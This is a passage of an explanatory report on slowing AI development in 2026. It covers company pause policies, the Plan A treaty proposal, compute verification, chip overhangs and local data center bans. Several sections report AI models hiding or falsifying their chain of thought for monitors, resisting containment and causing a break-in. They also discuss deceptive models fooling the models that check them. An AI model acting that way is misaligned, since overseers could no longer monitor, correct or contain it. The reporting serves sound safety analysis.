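| Day-long tasks | Year-long tasks | 4.6 years | 2.4 years |
| Week-long tasks | Year-long tasks | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Week-long tasks | Month-long tasks | 1.2 years | 8 months |

At the new rate of progress, none of these windows is long enough for four years of work, though the longest would have been at the old rate. If day-long tasks are the right starting point, the window opened in early 2026 and will close around the middle of 2028, before the slowdown in the growth of computing power that looks likely around 2029.

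AI may also make the research go much faster, but if people have to do a fraction *c* of the work themselves, such as choosing the questions and checking the answers, the whole project can go at most 1/*c* times faster. Suppose the remaining alignment research would take ten years at today's pace and people have to do a quarter of it. Even with unlimited AI labor, it would take two and a half years, slightly longer than the 2.4-year window.

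People still seem to have a lot to do, judging by OpenAI's internal measurements. The Next Web reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they worked themselves. But agents did almost none of the high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A company could also use the same AI labor to make its models more capable, which would close the window sooner. Altman acknowledged this in his post, saying that safety has to progress faster relative to capabilities than it had.

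Checking could also fail well before models can do year-long tasks. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki gave three reasons to expect this to become less reliable. First, reasoning increasingly blends with messages that developers have to supervise, which gives models an incentive to make it look good. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing any out. GPT-6 Astra can already do tasks without written reasoning that forecasters had not expected models to do that way until 2028 or later.

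Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. On this view, alignment research needs a slowdown of many years. Defenders of automated research can reply that the period in which AI can safely help never has to end if each generation of trusted models can check the next. That would work if the errors at each step were small and visible, but not if one generation learned to deceive its checkers, because the mistake would then pass to every later generation.

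A chip shortage would not help the plan much, since it would also slow the AI systems doing the alignment research. It would help much more if companies paused training stronger models and kept using their existing ones for safety research. Whether anyone would pause at that point depends partly on what the companies have promised.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for stronger models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed several testing rules but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling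 Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if its abilities were well short of the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place.

One of those thresholds covered AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but wrote that this was getting harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later the company replaced the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call the replacement the most significant update to the policy so far.

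The new policy has no general commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force in December, explains that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Google DeepMind's chief executive had voiced similar concerns.

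*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change, points out that the old promise was less firm than it sounded. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a model as capable as its own, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon build such a model has good safety measures, it will wait until its own measures are at least as good. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains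 free to pause in any other situation.

These conditions make some sense, because a company with a long lead loses little by waiting, and its wait delays the dangerous model for everyone. But safeguards are most likely to be late in a close race with careless competitors, and in that case the policy requires no delay.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections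 stronger than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, came closer to promising a pause. If a model approached a dangerous ability before the protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other precautions. The September 2025 version called for a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before launching a model that had crossed a threshold. It also called for this review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In 2025 the company also wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

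| Framework | If safeguards are late | If competitors do not wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | Pause training or deployment | Still pause, unless Anthropic revises the policy |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Report the risks and justify going ahead | No required delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at High, no further development at Critical | OpenAI may relax the requirements and must say so |
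| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No launch until the safety case passes review | Some protections may lapse |

All three companies have therefore made at least some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do, and each can defend this by pointing to the other two. These promises would work well if all the companies were already careful, but they don't stop a race by themselves. A promise to pause regardless of competitors might not stop a race either, and it would considerably hurt the company that kept it. But it would at least give the others some evidence that a pause was possible.

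### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, for example, it would have to grow 81-fold. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

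On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, rather than on its current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company had written a day earlier that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about that model alone.

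Counting expectations is sensible because a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research that caused it has finished. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration below a factor of two, but METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. But outsiders can't check expectations. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had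 some forecasts removed from METR's assessment.

Meeting the threshold does commit Anthropic to more safety work. It plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and log all critical AI development and have other AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble. An outside reviewer must examine its risk reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that competitors' models already pose, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve.

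Neither of the two conditions for a required delay seems to hold. Anthropic had no clear lead in November, since OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's. Anthropic can hardly have strong evidence that all its competitors have good safety measures when OpenAI's chief scientist says that no company has solved the problem well enough.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had disclosed the delay in a sequel to his September essay calling for slower development. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Eadicicco (2026),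 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

This is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back when its policy doesn't require it to. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But most safeguards take much longer than that to prepare. At the latest rate, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, and a safeguard that would have been a year late would still be more than ten months late.

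Holding back one model may also slow a company less than it seems to. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical abilities in cybersecurity, and moved it to more secure computers. According to The Next Web, the number of chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% over the following week, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the initial finding.

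### Models that never leave the company

In November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

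The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. But neither company denied the report. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and mentioned the delay in pretraining.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from people who misuse the models, and it would work at any speed of progress as long as nobody stole or matched them. It would do little about the dangers of using them inside the company, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills reported that unreleased models can already do harm from inside a company and were responsible for a break-in at Hugging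 Face, a site where developers share AI models. They can also speed up AI research, which brings the next, more dangerous model sooner.

A safeguard that applies only at release comes too late for these dangers, however long the company delays the release. Anthropic's policy covers internal models mainly by requiring reports. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days, and it may keep using the model in the meantime. Even the analysis may be wrong if one of the researchers who spoke to Axios is right that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Only a decision not to train the model would still work as a safeguard, and the current policy doesn't require Anthropic to make that decision if it has a close competitor.

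## Plans that make the slowdown themselves

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, so some people have tried to get every developer to slow down at once. The best-known attempt came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading company paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

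A six-month pause would not have achieved much. At the growth rates of the time, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled in six months, and time horizons nearly doubled. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of arguments about a later proposal, quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok asking what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe three years later. One answer is that the pause was also meant to give time to agree on shared safety rules, though Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy six months after the letter without having paused.

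### The case that restraint is feasible

Three months before the letter, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that people who feared AI were dismissing restraint too quickly. Societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers in many countries barely pursue human cloning, even without an explicit agreement between their governments. These examples show that technologies can be held back, but few of these technologies promised as much money and military power as AI does.

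The usual objection is that a country that slows down will lose a race. Grace replied with a simple game in which two sides each choose whether to build a powerful AI. A side that builds gives up one unit. If only one side builds, it takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both sides lose ten units and neither takes anything from the other. The table shows one side's average result.

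| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if both can count on it. This result depends on the chance of catastrophe, *p*. Building alone yields 9 − 20*p* on average, which is positive only if *p* is below 45%. In that range, each side should build regardless of what the other does, while above 90% neither should ever build.

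The median AI researcher in a survey that Grace cites put the chance of human extinction at only 5 to 10%, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But the payoffs are invented, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten units. If *p* is 7%, building alone stops being worthwhile once a side would lose about twelve times as much in a catastrophe as it could win. Even then, each side should build if it expects the other to. A slowdown therefore depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

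Others objected that great effort might delay AI by only a year or two. Grace answered that politics and public opinion can change a lot in a year, and that regulation and public distaste often delay technologies for longer than that. Others objected that regulators don't understand AI, and Grace replied that rules written by people who don't understand it still slow things down. That is true of a broad ban, but a badly aimed rule can miss the danger. The EU's high-risk duties, for example, could slow down software that ranks job applicants without affecting the largest training runs.

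Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. By late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had both publicly called for slower development, and the clearest result was Anthropic's six-week delay. This is evidence from two leaders rather than ten, but it suggests that convincing leaders doesn't achieve much without an agreement.

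### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, the writers give something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

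Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains most of the steps in *Introducing Plan A*.

1. The United States and China make a deal, in about 2029, after a presidential election dominated by AI. Other countries join later. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others can check.
2. Each country declares its computing power, and everyone stops new training runs while the negotiations continue.
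3. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. Nearly all chips go to licensed data centers that the other side's inspectors can visit.
4. Companies resume training under a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies must publish their methods, and the member countries decide which ones are too dangerous to use.
5. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts.
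6. Huge numbers of these AI systems, confined to guarded data centers, work on alignment. Around 2040, if people have become very certain that the systems are safe, governments give them control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence follows.

Under this plan, safety research would have about a decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, contrasting a decade or so of development with a single year on the current path.

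The writers considered a near-total halt, which they call Plan S, but thought it would probably not last. Alexander notes that the New START treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer halt would also give secret projects more time, and better chips and methods would eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous system. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who prefers Plan S, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut down AI development.

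Some critics reject the plan's premise that superintelligence is coming soon. If they are right, its inspections and limits on computing are unnecessary, and the technologist Ramez Naam calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a compromise in which both camps would agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them appeared. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that anyone would honor such a deal, since companies and governments have rushed past earlier red lines. A trigger like mass unemployment could also come too late, because it measures what AI has already done.

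The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the countries have no procedure for settling a dispute before they resort to destroying each other's data centers. This objection would apply even if everyone accepted the premise.

### Building the means to check

Inspectors need to distinguish a data center running an approved model from one secretly training a new model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the location of computing equipment, and how that equipment is divided between training and running models, among the things people can verify now or soon.

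The method closest to being used puts taps on a data center's cables to record a digital fingerprint of everything that goes in and out. Inspectors pick some of the recorded jobs at random and repeat them on a separate computer. The repeat should match if the declared model produced the answer. If they repeat one job in 1,000, a cheater who hides 5,000 jobs escapes with probability 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 0.7%. So inspectors can check a small fraction of jobs and still catch large-scale cheating, provided that the taps miss nothing.

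Alexander says the technology would take one to two years to prepare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. But *Fides*, an open-source testbed for the method, reports that Amodo reviewed 17 necessary pieces of engineering and found only four active, six not started and seven not on track.

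If the work takes one to two years from December 2026, it will finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. At the latest rate, time horizons will have grown tenfold by the first date and a hundredfold by the second. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, so taking two years would leave no time to spare. But governments could start now, because developing the equipment doesn't require a treaty. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost of less than $10 billion, plus an extra 0.1 to 1% on the cost of each new data center.

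Even good equipment can't inspect a data center that nobody has found. The plan estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so the other 1.5% would be about 300,000, as many as in xAI's first Colossus site. A project with all of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven weeks. But the plan calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to start a runaway software feedback loop. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favorable review, raises the concern that this estimate rests on uncertain guesses about how much computing power such a project would need. Publishing new methods could also help a secret project, which could use them without permission.

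### What piles up during a halt

A halt in training can leave a large overhang of chips and methods. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year through a three-year halt, developers end up with

$$2.5^3 \approx 16$$

times as much as they had at the start. If researchers also keep finding methods that triple algorithmic efficiency every year, but nobody uses them in training, effective compute can jump about 420-fold when the halt ends.

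An ability due after one year would then arrive after a little more than three, including time to train the new model, while one due after four years could still arrive almost on time.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a deal that collapsed could leave the world worse off than no deal. In Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway feedback loop about five times faster, and that a tenfold cut slows it by roughly the same factor. A loop that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start one. China would gain the most ground on the United States, because it would have more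 chips and free access to American methods.

Limiting chip production reduces this danger directly. The table applies the same estimate to a three-year halt under different rules for chips. The third row assumes that capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year before the halt.

| Chips during the halt | Capacity after three years | Length of a loop that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows fourfold a year | 64 times | About 3 weeks |
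| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 16 times | About 8 weeks |
| Yearly sales stop growing | 2.8 times | About 6 months |
| Production stops | No change | 1 year |

Plan A limits growth in the production of computing power to fourfold a year, which is faster than today's growth. The limit is meant for a future in which AI and robots have greatly sped up manufacturing.

Forethought would rather begin by freezing hardware and letting methods improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could still allow more chips, whereas destroying chips that companies already own would be very hard. The main drawback is that large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small ones that rely on new methods. Secret projects can also get hold of new methods more easily than chips. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one person who had worked on the plan guessed that heavy restrictions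 on chip supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Plan A's own answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States and China would each put their data centers where the other could destroy them, and each country's chips would need regular coded permission from the other to keep running. But Forethought doubts that a government would detect cheating quickly enough or go through with the threat. A government that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own and much of its economy, while the rival might already have copied its best model elsewhere.

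The jump may also be slower than these figures imply. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't make it finish sooner. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that the danger depends on how well people understand alignment when the loop begins, and a halt gives them time to learn.

The objection matters most to people who expect a shortage of chips to prevent a runaway loop. For them, a deal that lets chips pile up could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Someone who thinks the current path almost certainly ends in disaster has much less to lose from a deal that fails.

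### Towns that vote against data centers

A slowdown could also come from people who aren't trying to slow AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that all but one went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and at least five banned all data centers. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, had approved a permanent ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

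Nobody has published a reliable total of the capacity these votes affect. A 25-megawatt limit rules out any site for frontier training, since Amazon's site at New Carlisle is about 44 times larger. But a ban doesn't block any capacity in a town where nobody planned to build. Ballotpedia describes two disputed projects in Wisconsin, a 3.5 GW campus for OpenAI and Oracle and a 0.8 GW project in Janesville, where the November measure would require voters to approve any large development on the site. Their combined 4.3 GW is about 9% of the 50 GW that Epoch AI expected all US data centers to add between 2024 and 2030.

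Developers can often build in the next county instead, though finding a new site with power takes time. If local opposition delayed a tenth of the coming year's new capacity by a year, and total capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold, the total at the end of the year would be 6% lower than planned. That is a delay of about three and a half weeks. If opposition delayed half of the new capacity, the total would be nearly five months behind.

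State governments could do much more than towns. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Even state bans might send construction to other states or abroad.

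Safety planners can't count on local opposition to data centers to last. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the votes to anger over utility bills and pollution, and developers could try to address both. Chips could also pile up in warehouses until new sites open, creating another overhang.

### How far the late-2026 initiatives have got

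Four initiatives from November 2026 show how far governments and campaigners are from imposing a slowdown. The table compares them with Plan A, using the latest growth rate in time horizons.

| Initiative | Stage in early December 2026 | Next date | Growth in time horizons by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework | A call by the Secretary-General | November 2027 | 10-fold |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal | During 2027 | Up to 12-fold |
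| Paris Call | Signed | None | Unknown |
| California lawsuit | Filed | No date for a ruling | Unknown |
| Plan A | A published proposal | About 2029 | More than 100-fold |

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to win support for the Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

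The Paris Call is further along but less demanding. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). These three initiatives could make AI safer without slowing it, but none yet includes a limit on its pace.

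Public Citizen and other nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair business practices laws, seeking a halt to frontier AI development (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). A court order could take effect much sooner than a treaty, but it would bind only the companies sued. Chinese developers are about eight months behind, so a halt longer than that could let them catch up, unless they depend heavily on learning from American models.

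An international agreement would also need time to take effect. If countries met Guterres's deadline and then allowed companies 24 months to prepare, as the EU originally did for its duties on high-risk AI, the new rules would apply from November 2029. At the current pace, AI systems would by then complete projects that take a person more than ten years.
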